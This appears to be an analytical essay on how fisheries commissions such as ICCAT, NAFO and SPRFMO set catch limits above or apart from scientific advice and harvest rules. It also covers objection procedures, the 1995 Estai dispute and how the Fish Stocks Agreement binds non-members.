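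## When governments set the science aside: Atlantic bluefin tuna and other cases

ICCAT's members faced a small version of that test in 2025, when their management procedure called for a 6 percent cut in the catch of western Atlantic bluefin and they raised the limit by 13 percent instead. For 2007, before they had a procedure, they set the limit for eastern bluefin at about twice what scientists had advised, and fleets caught about twice the limit. The two decisions show how much a pre-agreed rule changed the commission's behavior.

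Atlantic bluefin form two stocks. The larger one spawns in the Mediterranean and the smaller one mainly in the Gulf of Mexico. ICCAT sets separate catch limits for the eastern and western Atlantic, although fish from both stocks cross the boundary to feed.

### The eastern limit, 2006–2010

In 2006 ICCAT's scientists warned that the eastern stock was shrinking as catches grew, and advised a catch of about 15,000 tonnes a year. In November the members adopted a plan to rebuild the stock by 2023, but its catch limit started at 29,500 tonnes and would have fallen only to 25,500 by 2010. The table gives the figures for the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean in tonnes, with catches taken from ICCAT's *BFT-Bluefin tuna (Thunnus thynnus)*, a summary of its records.

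| Year | Scientific advice | Catch limit | Estimated catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 26,000 | 32,000 | 50,000 |
| 2007 | 15,000 | 29,500 | 61,000 |
| 2008 | 15,000 | 28,500 | 24,500 |
| 2009 | 8,500–15,000 | 22,000 | 19,800 |
| 2010 | Consistent with the limit | 13,500 | 11,300 |

Fleets reported only about half of the 2007 catch. Members declared 32,767 tonnes, and scientists added 28,234 for fish they believed had gone unreported. These additions are rough. They bring the total for every year from 2000 to 2006 to almost exactly 50,000 tonnes, so the scientists must have worked back from a round number. The records include no additions after 2007, which makes the drop in 2008 look steeper than it probably was. Declared catches alone fell by a quarter in 2008.

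Tuna farming made it easy to hide catches because nobody weighed the fish at capture. Purse seiners caught bluefin alive and moved them into floating cages, which tugs towed to farms for months of fattening. ICCAT required papers for bluefin in international trade, but according to CITES's *Summary of Measures Taken Historically by ICCAT for Bluefin Tuna*, that scheme didn't cover fish eaten in the country that caught them and couldn't measure what went into the cages. Farming also paid for more boats. WWF estimated in 2008 that the Mediterranean purse seine fleet alone could catch about 55,000 tonnes a year, nearly four times the catch scientists advised for all fleets together.

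In 2007 the members responded to the overshoot with a new scheme to document every catch, including fish bound for farms, and a plan to deduct the excess from later quotas. They left the 2008 limit close to twice what scientists had advised.

ICCAT also commissioned an outside review from Glenn Hurry, an Australian official; Moritaka Hayashi, a Japanese law professor; and Jean-Jacques Maguire, a Canadian fisheries scientist. Their *Report of the Independent Review* (2008) found that the commission's founding texts and scientific advice were reasonably sound, and attributed its problems to members who did not follow them. It said the management of eastern bluefin was widely regarded as "an international disgrace" and urged members to suspend the fishery until they complied with ICCAT's rules.

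In November 2008 the members kept the fishery open and set limits of 22,000 tonnes for 2009 and 19,950 for 2010, although the scientists had advised between 8,500 and 15,000. They also tightened monitoring. A year later, in Recife, they failed to agree on a complete ban but cut the 2010 limit to 13,500 tonnes, as RTTNews' *ICCAT Slashes Atlantic Blue-fin Tuna Fishing Quota* reported. This was the first limit under the recovery plan to match the scientists' advice. The members also shortened the purse seine season to one month and agreed to remove their excess fishing capacity by 2013.

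### The failed trade ban of 2010

By the time of the Recife meeting, Monaco had proposed a ban on international commercial trade in Atlantic bluefin under the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES). Japan bought most of the catch, so a ban could have closed the main market without any decision by ICCAT. But Europeans would still have been free to sell to one another, and Japan could have entered a reservation and kept importing from any state that also entered one.

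CITES members voted on Monaco's proposal in Doha on 18 March 2010. It needed two thirds of the votes and got 20, with 68 against and 30 abstentions. Japan led the opposition and argued that ICCAT should manage tuna. CITES had circulated a history of ICCAT's measures for the debate. It describes the early catch limits as "largely ineffective", but it also lists the tighter rules of 2008 and 2009, which gave delegates a reason to let ICCAT try again.

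The proposal probably influenced the Recife decision even though it failed, because members cut the limit by a third while it was pending. But fear of a trade ban can't explain why ICCAT kept the eastern limit near 13,000 tonnes through 2014, after the vote, or why catches stayed close to it.

### How much of the recovery was luck

The eastern stock then grew quickly. ICCAT raised the limit to 36,000 tonnes by 2020 and 40,570 by 2023. ICCAT's *Report of the Second 2026 Intersessional Meeting of the Bluefin Tuna Species* (2026) estimates that spawning biomass rose by another 21 percent between 2021 and 2024, and puts the chance that fleets were overfishing the stock in 2024 at less than 2 percent.

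The cut in catches was large enough to account for much of this. Even if we ignore the unreported fish, catches fell by 65 percent between 2007 and 2010. With a biomass of 300,000 tonnes and a catch of 100,000, the invented stock shrinks by 16,000 tonnes a year. If states cut the catch by 65 percent, the stock grows by 49,000 tonnes a year instead. For luck alone to produce the same gain, natural growth would have to be 77 percent higher than normal. ICCAT had also raised the minimum size for most eastern bluefin to 30 kilograms, so more young fish lived long enough to spawn.

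Luck may have played some part. The assessment models show a run of unusually good spawning from 1990 to the early 2000s, which would have supplied many of the adults that rebuilt the stock. But ICCAT's scientists doubt that the run was real. It coincides with the years of illegal fishing, and fitting a model to very large catches may inflate its estimates of how many young fish were born. The data on the sizes and ages of fish from that time may be too poor to settle the question.

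If the good years were real, the cuts came just in time to benefit from them, and the same cuts might have rebuilt a less lucky stock much more slowly. Policy deserves more of the credit if the good years were an artifact. But even if they were real, a fleet able to take 55,000 tonnes would probably have caught most of the extra fish without the cuts. I would therefore give policy the larger share of the credit in either case, with luck mainly affecting the speed of the recovery.

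In 2006 the scientists advised a limit of 15,000 tonnes for a depleted eastern stock and a fleet that hid half its catch. The limit is now more than three times that, but a recovered stock can support far more fishing, so the increase doesn't show that the advice was wrong. The illegal catches still make it hard to tell how fully the stock has recovered. The old catch figures are so uncertain that the scientists trust their models to estimate fishing pressure but not to compare the stock's biomass with the level that produces MSY.

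ICCAT had no harvest control rule for bluefin during this period. Its members set catch limits far above the scientific advice for three seasons, then turned the fishery around through ordinary negotiation, after a public scandal and under threat of a trade ban.

### What the procedure produced in 2025

ICCAT adopted a management procedure for both bluefin stocks in November 2022. The procedure combines several indices of abundance for each side of the ocean and sets the catch limit at a fixed share of the result. The first limits, for 2023 to 2025, were 40,570 tonnes in the east and 2,726 tonnes in the west.

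Before the second run, scientists received a new estimate of the western stock from close-kin mark-recapture. Researchers compared the DNA of about 9,000 adults from western fisheries with that of about 4,000 larvae from the Gulf of Mexico and found 56 parent-offspring matches. Such matches are more common in smaller populations, so their number indicates how many adults there are. The researchers estimated that there were about 21,000 tonnes of fish aged eight and over in 2018, with a typical error of 19 percent, according to *ICCAT Increases Western Atlantic Bluefin Quota, to Mixed Reviews* (2025), a post on an American angler's blog.

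That was higher than most of the 48 simulated versions of the stock that scientists had used to test the procedure, but within their range. When the scientists adjusted the simulations to fit it, their middle estimate of the western stock in 2016 rose from about 70 percent of the biomass that produces MSY to about 100 percent.

They then had to decide whether this was an exceptional circumstance, which would have allowed members to set aside the procedure's output. The protocol's test was whether the stock was in a state "not previously considered to be plausible". According to a presentation to the members (ICCAT, 2025), some scientists said the test was not met, because the simulations had already covered a stock of that size. Others replied that the new estimate substantially changed their view of the stock and affected how well the procedure would meet its objectives.

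The first group read the protocol more accurately, since a value inside the tested range had presumably been considered plausible. But the second group was right that a procedure can be safe across a wide range and still be poorly tuned for the most likely values. The protocol had no category for this kind of evidence. The scientists did not reach consensus and gave the members two sets of figures, in tonnes a year.

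| | East | West | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits for 2023–2025 | 40,570 | 2,726 | 43,296 |
| Procedure as adopted, 2026–2028 | 48,403 | 2,568 | 50,971 |
| Procedure retuned to the genetic data | 45,191 | 2,963 | 48,154 |
| Limits that members set for 2026–2028 | 48,403 | 3,081.6 | 51,485 |

The retuned version raised the western figure but lowered the eastern one by 3,212 tonnes. Members took the original procedure's higher eastern figure and set a western limit above the figure in either version, so their total is larger than either total the scientists offered.

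### From tolerance to quota

The figure of 3,081.6 tonnes is exactly 120 percent of 2,568. Under the exceptional-circumstances protocol, a total catch of up to 120 percent of the procedure's output did not count as exceptional. This margin keeps a modest overshoot from reopening the procedure. In 2024, for example, western fleets caught 2,961 tonnes, exceeding their limit of 2,726 by 9 percent, and the procedure stayed in force.

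In November 2025 the members added that margin to the quota. In the opening paragraphs of their decision (ICCAT, 2025), they acknowledge that the procedure's figure, 2,568, "shall be used" unless scientists confirm exceptional circumstances. They then cite the 120 percent clause, and in the fourth operative paragraph they set the limit at 3,081.6. Strictly speaking, the clause defines when a catch is too large to ignore and does not authorize members to set a limit that high.

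Using up the margin leaves no room for mistakes. If fleets exceeded the new limit by 9 percent, as they did the old one in 2024, they would catch about 3,350 tonnes, 30 percent more than the procedure allows. Members partly addressed this by agreeing to treat any western catch above 3,081.6 tonnes as an exceptional circumstance. But they also agreed to let unused quota be carried forward. The United States, Canada and Japan can carry forward up to 10 percent of their allocations, and the three smallest quota holders up to 100 percent. The catch could therefore exceed 3,081.6 tonnes even if every member kept to its own quota.

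Members also moved 100 tonnes from the eastern limit to the United States and Canada to cover bluefin that longliners catch by accident near the boundary. That transfer is why some accounts put the western increase at 17 percent, while ICCAT puts it at 13 percent.

### The arguments over the western increase

The European Union later said that ICCAT had "already stretched the scientific advice to the maximum" and that the EU had made its discomfort clear at the meeting. Yet the draft decision, ICCAT (2025), names the EU as a sponsor along with the United States and Canada. The EU had an interest in a deal because its fleets hold much of the eastern quota, which rose by 7,833 tonnes. The Fisherman's *U.S. Gets Small Bluefin Increase For ’26 While Europe Goes All In* reports complaints from the American industry that Europe had gained far more.

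Conservation groups objected mainly to the process. Harveststrategies.org, a website that several of them support, argued in a passage quoted on the angler's blog that the scientists should have decided whether circumstances were exceptional before revising anything. Instead, they produced a second set of figures first, which allowed days of debate over ten formal proposals. WWF warned that the decision could set a bad example for other stocks.

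The case for the increase is stronger than these criticisms suggest. ICCAT's science committee called the genetic estimate "a breakthrough", and the members' limit is only 4 percent above the figure that takes it into account. The limit exceeds the original procedure's figure by 514 tonnes a year for three years, and the stock seems to be growing. In July 2026 ICCAT's scientists estimated that western fishing mortality in 2024 was 69 percent of their benchmark, with less than a 1 percent chance of overfishing. Members could not have known that result when they set the limit, but it makes serious harm by 2028 unlikely.

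Those arguments would justify 2,963 tonnes with the matching cut in the east, but not combining the best figure for each side and then adding 119 tonnes. The decision damages the agreement more than the fish. Under the procedure, western fleets would have given up 158 tonnes, its first cut for either area, but members replaced the cut with an increase.

The procedure restrained ICCAT's members to some degree. They had set the eastern limit for 2007 at 197 percent of the advice, while in 2025 nobody could get agreement on more than 120 percent of the rule's output in the west. Members followed the rule exactly in the east, though that was easy because it allowed a large increase. The comparison slightly overstates the procedure's effect, since ICCAT had been following scientific advice on eastern bluefin for years before the procedure existed, and governments face less pressure when a stock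 is healthy than when it is collapsing.

### Which fish count

Within weeks of the new limit, in January 2026, the United States told ICCAT that it would keep reporting its recreational catch of western bluefin but would no longer count it against its quota, leaving all 1,572 tonnes to commercial boats (ICCAT, *Letter from the United States Delegation regarding recreational catches of western Atlantic*, 2026). It argued that the 2022 measure did not require members to count recreational fish, although the 2025 decision had replaced that measure.

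Canada, Japan and the EU disagreed. They pointed out that the scientists had tested the procedure on the assumption that the limit covered every fish killed, whoever caught it. Canada added that when ICCAT treats recreational fishing differently, it states this explicitly in its measures. Their reading is more convincing, because the limit includes even dead fish that crews throw back. ICCAT's secretariat replied that it had no authority to interpret the rules.

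Japan put the American recreational catch at 451 tonnes in 2024. If every member caught its full western quota and American anglers took another 451 tonnes, the total would be about 3,530 tonnes, or 38 percent above the procedure's output. The EU and Japan said the United States would have to deduct any excess from its next quota. This has worked before. NOAA Fisheries' *Atlantic Bluefin Tuna Fisheries 2025 Year in Review* (2026) describes managing the 2025 season conservatively to make up for exceeding the American quota in 2024. But it only works if countries agree on which fish to count.

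### Indian Ocean skipjack and northeast Atlantic mackerel

In the Indian Ocean, the tuna commission's members accepted the catch limit their rule produced and then exceeded it. The 2016 skipjack rule gave a limit of 470,029 tonnes a year for 2018 to 2020, but fleets caught about 607,000 tonnes in 2018, 29 percent over the limit. They also exceeded the annual limit of 513,572 tonnes for 2021 to 2023. The commission had not divided the limit into national quotas, so no single government was clearly in breach. Limits on yellowfin added to the skipjack catch by encouraging purse seiners to fish around floating objects, where they catch more skipjack.

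The stock withstood these catches. A 2023 assessment put it at about half its unfished biomass, above the target of 40 percent, and the rule then allowed 628,606 tonnes a year for 2024 to 2026. This is little evidence that the rule works, because the fleets had not been following it. They were relying on a fast-breeding species and good spawning conditions. Six years of such catches could have seriously depleted a slower-growing species.

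The governments that fish for northeast Atlantic mackerel had no rule they all accepted. They had argued for years over how to share the stock, and they set their own quotas, which together exceeded ICES's advice by roughly 40 percent on average after 2010. For 2026 ICES advised catching no more than 174,357 tonnes, 70 percent less than it advised for 2025. In December 2025 Norway, the United Kingdom, the Faroe Islands and Iceland agreed on 299,010 tonnes, 71 percent above the advice. The EU, which also fishes the stock, was outside the deal and condemned it.

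The four mackerel states could fairly say they had accepted a cut of 48 percent from the previous year's advice, a heavy loss for crews and processors in one season. Many harvest control rules would also have softened the first cut with a stability clause. But scientists have tested such a clause as part of the whole rule, and it commits members to further cuts. The four states chose the size of their cut after seeing the advice, much as Canada's minister did with northern cod in 1989.

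### Signs that members are stretching a rule

The simplest check is to divide both the adopted limit and the actual catch by the rule's output. The first ratio would have shown the problem with the western bluefin decision but not the skipjack overshoot, where only the catch was too high. An excess in a single year may be an accident, but one that lasts through two limit periods, as it did for skipjack, means that members are not trying to stay within the rule.

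An adopted limit that exactly equals a boundary in the rule's text is suspicious, because scientific estimates rarely fall there by chance. A change in what counts toward the limit is also suspicious, because it can make a fishery look compliant while more fish die. Observers should therefore add up deaths from all sources and compare the total with trade records where those exist.

New evidence is harder to judge, because a commission that ignored it would manage its fish badly. One test is whether members apply new evidence when it lowers the catch as well as when it raises it. ICCAT's members failed that test in 2025, when they disregarded the retuned figure for the east. Another test is whether scientists decided that the evidence was exceptional before anyone calculated the catch it would allow, since delegates who have seen two numbers will argue for the one they prefer.

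Missing data can be an early warning. The scientists who checked the eastern stock in 2026 had no size data from Spain's fleet for 2022 to 2024, although Spain is one of the largest harvesters. The procedure that sets the catch limit uses only abundance indices, so the gap did not change the limit, but it weakened the assessment used to check whether the procedure is failing.

Official descriptions are a poor guide to how closely catch limits follow the management procedures. ICCAT's press release on its 2025 meeting described the new bluefin limits as "based on the current management procedures" (ICCAT, 2025), which is accurate for the east but overstates how closely the western limit follows the procedure. The members have promised to set the limits for 2029 to 2031 "strictly in accordance" with the procedure, but the same sentence lets them revise it in 2028. The promise will constrain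 them if they settle the revised formula before they learn what catch it gives each side.

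## Objection procedures that let members opt out

ICCAT's members raised the western bluefin limit together. In many regional bodies, a member can also exempt itself from a limit alone by sending the secretariat a written objection before a deadline. The limit then binds the other members but not the objector, which stays in the organization and keeps its vote.

### Deadlines and chains of objections

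Under ICCAT's 1966 convention, a catch limit takes effect six months after the secretariat notifies members. If a member objects in that time, the limit is delayed by another 60 days, during which others may object too. If a majority objects, the limit binds nobody. NAFO's original rules gave members 60 days to object, and another 40 days if any member did. An objection in that second period could give the rest 30 more days. NAFO members could also give a year's notice to opt out of a measure that had been in force for a year.

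The extra time protects members that accepted a cut only because their competitors had. If a competitor opts out, they can reconsider, but their objections can then prompt further objections.

Swan (2004), in *Decision-making in Regional Fishery Bodies or Arrangements*, reviewed 11 bodies and found that a measure could take effect between 60 days and six months after adoption if nobody objected. With objections, the longest wait ranged from about 100 days to eight months or more. A limit that ICCAT adopts in November might therefore not take effect until the following summer.

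### Whether members should be able to opt out

The best argument for objection procedures is that they make majority voting possible. Few governments would join a body that could outvote them on their own fleet's catch if they couldn't opt out. They would probably insist on consensus instead, and the least willing member could then block every cut in catches.

Suppose ten states share the invented stock equally. It has fallen to 300 thousand tonnes and grows by 84 thousand tonnes a year before fishing, but the states are catching 100 thousand. Nine want to reduce the limit to 80 thousand. Under consensus, the tenth can block the cut, and the stock keeps shrinking. Under majority voting with objections, nine states cut their catch from 10 thousand tonnes each to 8 thousand, and the objector keeps catching 10 thousand. The total is 82 thousand, so the stock starts to grow. A second objector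 would raise the total to 84 thousand and stop the growth, and a third would raise it to 86 thousand, so the stock would shrink again.

Majority voting with a right to object works better than consensus only if few members object and the objectors don't catch much. But the members with the largest catches lose the most when catches are cut, so they have the most reason to object. An objector also benefits from the others' restraint, and the threat of an objection can weaken a measure before anyone votes on it.

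Objections also weaken agreements made in advance. A member can help write a harvest control rule, then object to the first catch limit that requires it to give something up. If it has ratified the Fish Stocks Agreement, it must still take the agreed action under Article 6, because an objection in a regional body doesn't cancel duties under another treaty. But another state would have to bring a case to enforce that duty.

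### Four designs

| Design | Deadline | What the member must show | What applies meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free objection: ICCAT's 1966 convention, NAFO until 2017 | Six months at ICCAT, 60 days at NAFO | Nothing | Any limit the objector sets for itself |
| Stated reasons: NAFO since 2017 | 60 days | Its reasons, and the measures it will take instead | The objector's own measures, which a panel may review |
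| Limited grounds and a fast panel: the South Pacific body | 60 days | Discrimination or a breach of international law, and an alternative with equivalent effect | The objector's alternative, until a panel reports |
| No opt-out: WCPFC in the western Pacific | 30 days to request a review | Discrimination or a breach of international law | Nobody has to apply the decision until the review ends |

WCPFC members can vote on most matters if they fail to reach consensus, but a proposal needs a three-quarters majority both in the Pacific island group and among the other members. Decisions on dividing the catch require consensus. In practice members seek consensus on nearly everything, so a government that dislikes a measure usually blocks or weakens it before adoption. For example, members have not agreed on how to divide the South Pacific albacore catch, so there are no national quotas for a government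 to object to.

### The northwest Atlantic and the *Estai*

NAFO shows what can happen under free objection. When Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, they brought large trawler fleets that had lost most of their access to Canadian waters. From the mid-1980s the Community objected to many of NAFO's quotas and set its own, often several times as high. It argued that Canada's F0.1 target, which NAFO followed, was too cautious, and it preferred the higher fishing rate that gives the largest catch per young fish. Because the Community could opt out by objecting, its vessels could legally fish for northern cod outside Canada's zone despite the NAFO moratorium.

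The Community had become more cooperative by the early 1990s, but cod and flatfish had collapsed and its fleets had moved into deeper water to catch Greenland halibut. In September 1994 NAFO set its first catch limit for that stock, 27,000 tonnes for 1995. The Community had recently been taking most of the catch, while Canada claimed priority as the coastal state. In February 1995 members voted six to five to give Canada 16,300 tonnes of the 1995 limit and the Community 3,400.

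The Community objected in March and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes, or 69 percent of the total allowable catch. It said it accepted that limit and disputed only its share. But if every other member had also caught its full quota, the combined catch would have reached 42,230 tonnes, 56 percent above the limit.

The objection was legal under NAFO's rules. Canada responded by extending its fisheries law to Spanish and Portuguese vessels on the high seas, where normally only the flag state may act. On 9 March 1995 Canadian patrol vessels chased the Spanish trawler *Estai*, fired warning shots and seized it about 245 nautical miles from the coast. Canada recovered the net the crew had cut away, and said its mesh was illegally small and that the ship had a hidden hold containing a protected species. Later that month, Canadian officers cut the net of another Spanish trawler, the *Pescamar Uno*.

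Canada and the Community settled in April. Canada's quota for 1995 fell to 10,000 tonnes, and Community vessels could take another 5,013 tonnes during the rest of the year. That was more than NAFO's vote had given them for the whole year but far less than they had claimed. Canada dropped the charges against the *Estai* and stopped applying its law to Spanish and Portuguese vessels. They also agreed to put observers on every vessel, which NAFO then required of all its members.

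Spain sued Canada at the International Court of Justice. In 1998 the court ruled by 12 votes to 5 that it had no jurisdiction, because Canada had excluded such disputes before the seizure. No court decided whether the quota split was fair or the seizure lawful. NAFO had no quick way to review either the vote or the objection, so the result depended mainly on what each side was willing to do at sea and in negotiation.

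### Review panels in the South Pacific

The states that founded the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO) in 2009 tried to keep members from using objections to opt out. A member may object only if a decision "unjustifiably discriminates in form or in fact" against it or breaches SPRFMO's convention or other relevant international law. The objecting member must adopt an alternative measure with equivalent effect, and a panel reports on the objection within 45 days of being set up. Members have used the procedure in three disputes, all over shares of the jack mackerel catch.

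| Objector | Quota it received (tonnes) | Quota it claimed (tonnes) | Did the panel find discrimination? | What the panel allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2013 | 0 | 19,944 | Yes | Fishing only if the total catch seemed likely to stay below its limit |
| Ecuador, 2018 | A small share | A larger share | No | No increase |
| Russia, 2023 | 32,649 | 35,452 | Yes, in the procedure | 33,974 tonnes |

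In 2013 members urgently needed a low catch limit. By 2010 the spawning stock had fallen to an estimated 3 percent of its unfished level, according to the SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2013). At its first meeting, the commission set a total catch limit of 360,000 tonnes and divided it according to each member's catch in 2010.

Russia had reported 41,315 tonnes for that year, all from a ship called the *Lafayette*. French inspectors had boarded the ship and found no fishing gear, and Peru's records showed that four Peruvian vessels had transferred 31,275 tonnes to the *Lafayette*. The other members disregarded the Russian figure, which left Russia with no quota.

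The panel said it couldn't determine where the rest of the *Lafayette*'s fish had come from. But it accepted Russia's claim of discrimination, finding no convincing reason to give nothing to a state with a long history in the fishery, or to let other members gain from its exclusion. It still rejected the 19,944 tonnes, because other fleets were already relying on their quotas. Russia got no guaranteed catch. It could fish only once it had concluded from the catch reports that the total was unlikely to reach 360,000 tonnes, and had to stop if the total reached that limit.

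Ecuador entered the fishery in 2015 with a quota of 1,100 tonnes. *Assessing the role of equity in fisheries allocation decisions* (Visser, 2018) discusses Ecuador's objection to the measure that members adopted in February 2018. According to FERU, a fisheries economics group at the University of British Columbia, the panel that reviewed the objection found that the measure neither discriminated nor broke the law, and that Ecuador's proposed alternative was not equivalent.

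Ecuador did better in negotiation. In 2020 the commission gave it a new share without reducing any other member's percentage, and by 2022 its limit was 11,374 tonnes, including catches in its own waters. It transferred nearly all of this limit to other members and caught 5 tonnes.

The 2023 dispute began when Chile, which had been taking more than three quarters of the catch, asked for a larger share. Members also wanted to make room for Belize, the Cook Islands and Panama. They raised the total catch limit by 20 percent but cut most members' percentage shares by about 8 percent to accommodate these changes. Russia's quota rose from 29,543 to 32,649 tonnes, but it objected and claimed the full 20 percent increase. China also objected, then withdrew its objection.

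Russia argued that nobody could reduce its percentage without its consent. The SPRFMO Review Panel replied in its *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2023) that this would make it impossible to change any share. The panel nevertheless found that the process had discriminated against Russia. Members had negotiated for only five days over percentages meant to last ten years, and hadn't explained why every reduced share fell by the same proportion. Of the six members that had made significant catches since 2017, three voted against the measure. Ten of the votes in favor came from members without significant catches, which either had no quota or had transferred theirs.

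The finding is open to question, because the same hurried process applied to everyone and no member had objected to it at the start. The finding could encourage members that lose a vote to complain about procedure. But it gives the majority a reason to explain its decisions and negotiate for longer, which might have helped NAFO in 1995.

The panel allowed Russia a 15 percent increase, the usual maximum yearly change in the total catch. That gave Russia 1,325 tonnes more than the commission had allowed, just under half of what it sought and about 0.1 percent of the total. The panel thought this was unlikely to push catches over the total, because Russia often left part of its quota uncaught.

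A much larger problem arose outside the objection procedure. In 2022 the jack mackerel catch exceeded the recommended total for the whole stock by 59,000 tonnes. Some members blamed Peru's catches, most of which come from national waters that the measure doesn't cover.

All three panels reported within 12 weeks of the objection. That is fast for international law, but by the 2023 hearing, fleets had already caught about two thirds of the year's total.

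### Objections in the Indian Ocean

In the Indian Ocean tuna commission, a two-thirds majority can adopt a binding measure, and members then have 120 days to object without having to prove anything. If one does, the others get another 60 days to object. If more than a third of the members object, the measure binds nobody.

Six members, including India, Indonesia, Iran and Oman, objected to the 2021 plan to rebuild yellowfin. They were still bound by limits in older versions of the plan. But several of them have large yellowfin fisheries, so their objections made it much harder to reduce the total catch to the level scientists advised.

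In February 2023 a majority voted to ban fishing around drifting objects for 72 days a year. Purse seiners use these objects to attract tuna, including young yellowfin and bigeye. The European Union, whose fleet depends heavily on this method, objected, as did several coastal states. The ban lapsed after more than a third of the members objected. In 2024 members agreed to reduce the number of drifting objects each vessel may use but did not restore the ban.

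The one-third rule spares members from obeying a measure that much of the fishery ignores, but it also lets a minority that lost a vote cancel the result for everyone.

### How often members object, and what reforms have changed

The use of objections varies greatly between bodies. SPRFMO's *Article 17*, a web page current in April 2026, lists only the three objections that went to a panel. China's brings the total since 2013 to four. The European Community objected to NAFO quotas year after year in the late 1980s, and Denmark later did the same over the small shrimp quota for Greenland and the Faroe Islands. At ICCAT, Turkey has objected to its share of eastern bluefin. Most of these disputes were about shares, although the Community and the Indian Ocean objectors also resisted the conservation measures. Counting objections understates their influence, because members may weaken a proposal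 to avoid one.

In 2006 the Fish Stocks Agreement's review conference urged regional bodies to stop objectors from undermining conservation and to require them to describe their alternative measures. NAFO's members adopted such a reform in 2007, but it took effect only in May 2017, after enough of them had ratified it.

ICCAT has been slower to reform its objection procedure. In 2009, a working group recommended adding "due process and conditions" to objections while preserving the right to object (ICCAT (2009)). In 2012, ICCAT adopted a non-binding resolution asking objectors to give reasons and describe their alternatives. In November 2019, members adopted amendments that would make reasons compulsory and restrict the permitted grounds. Three quarters of the members must accept the amendments before they enter into force. By early 2025 they were still not in force, so the 1966 rules continued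 to apply.

Reform is slow partly because the members that value the right to object freely must agree to give it up. It is much easier to write limits on objections into a new convention, as the South Pacific states did.

### What a drafter should require

An opt-out should let a member dispute its share of the total catch but not the total itself. The 2023 panel said that members should set the total before dividing it, and independently of the shares. If the objector's extra catch has to fit within the total, a successful objection can't harm the stock.

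The objector should also follow the measure until a panel reports. This probably wouldn't have reduced Russia's catch in 2023, because all fleets together had caught only 3,340 tonnes on the high seas by April. But it would be unfair to a state with no quota, such as Russia in 2013, which could lose the whole season. Members could deal with this by holding back part of the total allowable catch until the deadline for objections has passed and any panel has reported. A 2 percent reserve would have covered Russia's 2023 claim to an extra 0.3 percent, but not its 2013 claim to 5.5 percent. Members would have to decide how large a claim the reserve should cover, and all of them would have to wait for part of their catch.

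Objections should expire after a year unless the member renews them with new reasons. Members should also agree that any catch above the disputed quota won't count toward future shares. Otherwise a state could object in order to build up a catch record, then use that record to claim a larger quota.

For a harvest control rule, the timing of the right to object matters most. Members should be able to object when the organization adopts the rule, before they know which of them it will hurt, and again when the organization formally reviews it. They should not be able to object to a yearly catch limit just because the rule lowered it. A government could still challenge a calculation error or an unfair division of the catch, but to avoid the cut itself, it would have to leave the organization.

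## Binding non-members and free riders

Members of a regional fisheries body can still negotiate with a member that objects to a catch limit. But the limit does not bind states that never joined, because a treaty creates duties only for the states that accept it. Normally only a ship's flag state can police the ship on the high seas, so an owner who dislikes a quota can register the ship in a country that has none.

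Suppose the invented stock is at 300 thousand tonnes and growing by 84 thousand tonnes a year before fishing. Members cut their annual catch to 50 thousand tonnes so that the stock can grow by 34 thousand. An outside fleet that takes a tenth of the fish each year catches 30 thousand, and the growth shrinks to 4 thousand. If the stock does reach 500 thousand tonnes, the same fleet, with no extra effort, catches 50 thousand a year, which is half the maximum sustainable yield. The European Union described this problem in a 1998 regulation on bluefin imports, published on EUR-Lex. It said that ICCAT members' fishermen had to reduce their catches, but that the members could not manage the stock effectively unless outsiders cooperated too.

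### Joining, applying the rules or staying away

Under Article 8(3) of the Fish Stocks Agreement, states that fish a shared stock on the high seas can either join the regional body that manages it or agree to apply its rules without joining. Article 8(4) gives access to the fish only to states that do one or the other. Under Article 17(2), a state that does neither must not authorize vessels flying its flag to fish for the stocks that the body regulates.

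For example, a government that ratifies the agreement and has ships fishing for Atlantic tuna must respect ICCAT's current and future limits, even if it has never attended an ICCAT meeting. Under Article 17(4), ICCAT's members must share information about outsiders' vessels and take lawful measures to deter those vessels from undermining the rules.

Article 21 also lets inspectors from a state that has ratified the agreement and belongs to a regional body board vessels from any other party on the high seas that body covers, even if the vessel's flag state is not a member. If the inspectors find clear grounds to suspect a violation, they notify the flag state, which must respond within three working days and either investigate or authorize the inspecting state to do so. If it does neither and the suspected violation is serious, such as fishing without a license or a quota, the inspectors may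 stay on board and require the captain to sail to port.

The procedure's weak point is that the flag state can take the case back at any time. According to the Dutch government's treaty database, Austria declared when it ratified in 2003 that a flag state's decision not to prosecute should not count as a failure to act. On that reading, a lenient flag state can end a case by taking it over and dropping it.

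### Parties and absentees

The agreement had 96 parties in September 2026: 95 states and the European Union. Albania was the latest to join, in June. The table shows the main fishing states that remain outside the agreement and whether they have accepted the 1982 Law of the Sea convention. The source for the second column is the United Nations' *Chronological lists of ratifications of, accessions and successions to the Convention*.

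| State | Fish Stocks Agreement | 1982 convention |
|---|---|---|
| China | Signed in 1996, never ratified | Party |
| Argentina | Signed in 1995, never ratified | Party |
| Mexico | Never signed | Party |
| Peru | Never signed | Not a party |
| Türkiye | Never signed | Not a party |

China matters most because it has the world's largest distant-water fleet, as IANS's *China opts out of global pact despite being worst illegal fishing offender* (2026) notes. But China belongs to most of the bodies that manage the waters where its ships fish, including WCPFC, ICCAT and the South Pacific body, so their catch limits bind it. It has not accepted the duty to respect bodies it hasn't joined, or boarding under Article 21. WCPFC partly closes the boarding gap with its own procedure, which covers all its members.

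### Whether the duties bind everyone

Some lawyers argue that parts of the agreement have become customary law, which binds states whether or not they ratify. A rule becomes customary when states widely follow it because they believe the law requires it. A state that objected consistently while the rule was forming can be exempt.

The argument is convincing for the general duty to cooperate. The 1982 convention already makes high-seas fishing subject to that duty, and 170 parties had accepted the convention by May 2025. Article 17(1) provides only that a state outside a regional body "is not discharged" from the duty, so it mainly confirms an existing obligation.

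The argument is much weaker for the ban on access and for boarding. Article 21 limits boarding to parties' vessels, and Article 33 asks parties to encourage other states to join, which would matter less if the same duties already bound those states. Defenders can answer that the text dates from 1995, before any custom could have formed, but large fishing states have declined to ratify for three decades. Those that apply regional rules usually do so as members, so their conduct is weak evidence of what they think they would owe as non-members.

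Even where the duty to cooperate binds a non-member, it is vague. A government can send an observer, answer letters and keep issuing fishing licenses. The duty is most useful to members as a justification for closing their ports or markets to such a state's fish.

### Taiwan as a "fishing entity"

Taiwan has one of the largest tuna longline fleets, but the UN does not treat it as a state, so it cannot ratify the agreement. Article 1(3) addresses this by applying the agreement, with the necessary changes, to "fishing entities" whose vessels fish on the high seas. Under Article 17(3), members of regional bodies must ask these entities to cooperate fully, and the entities are to receive benefits from the fishery "commensurate with their commitment to comply".

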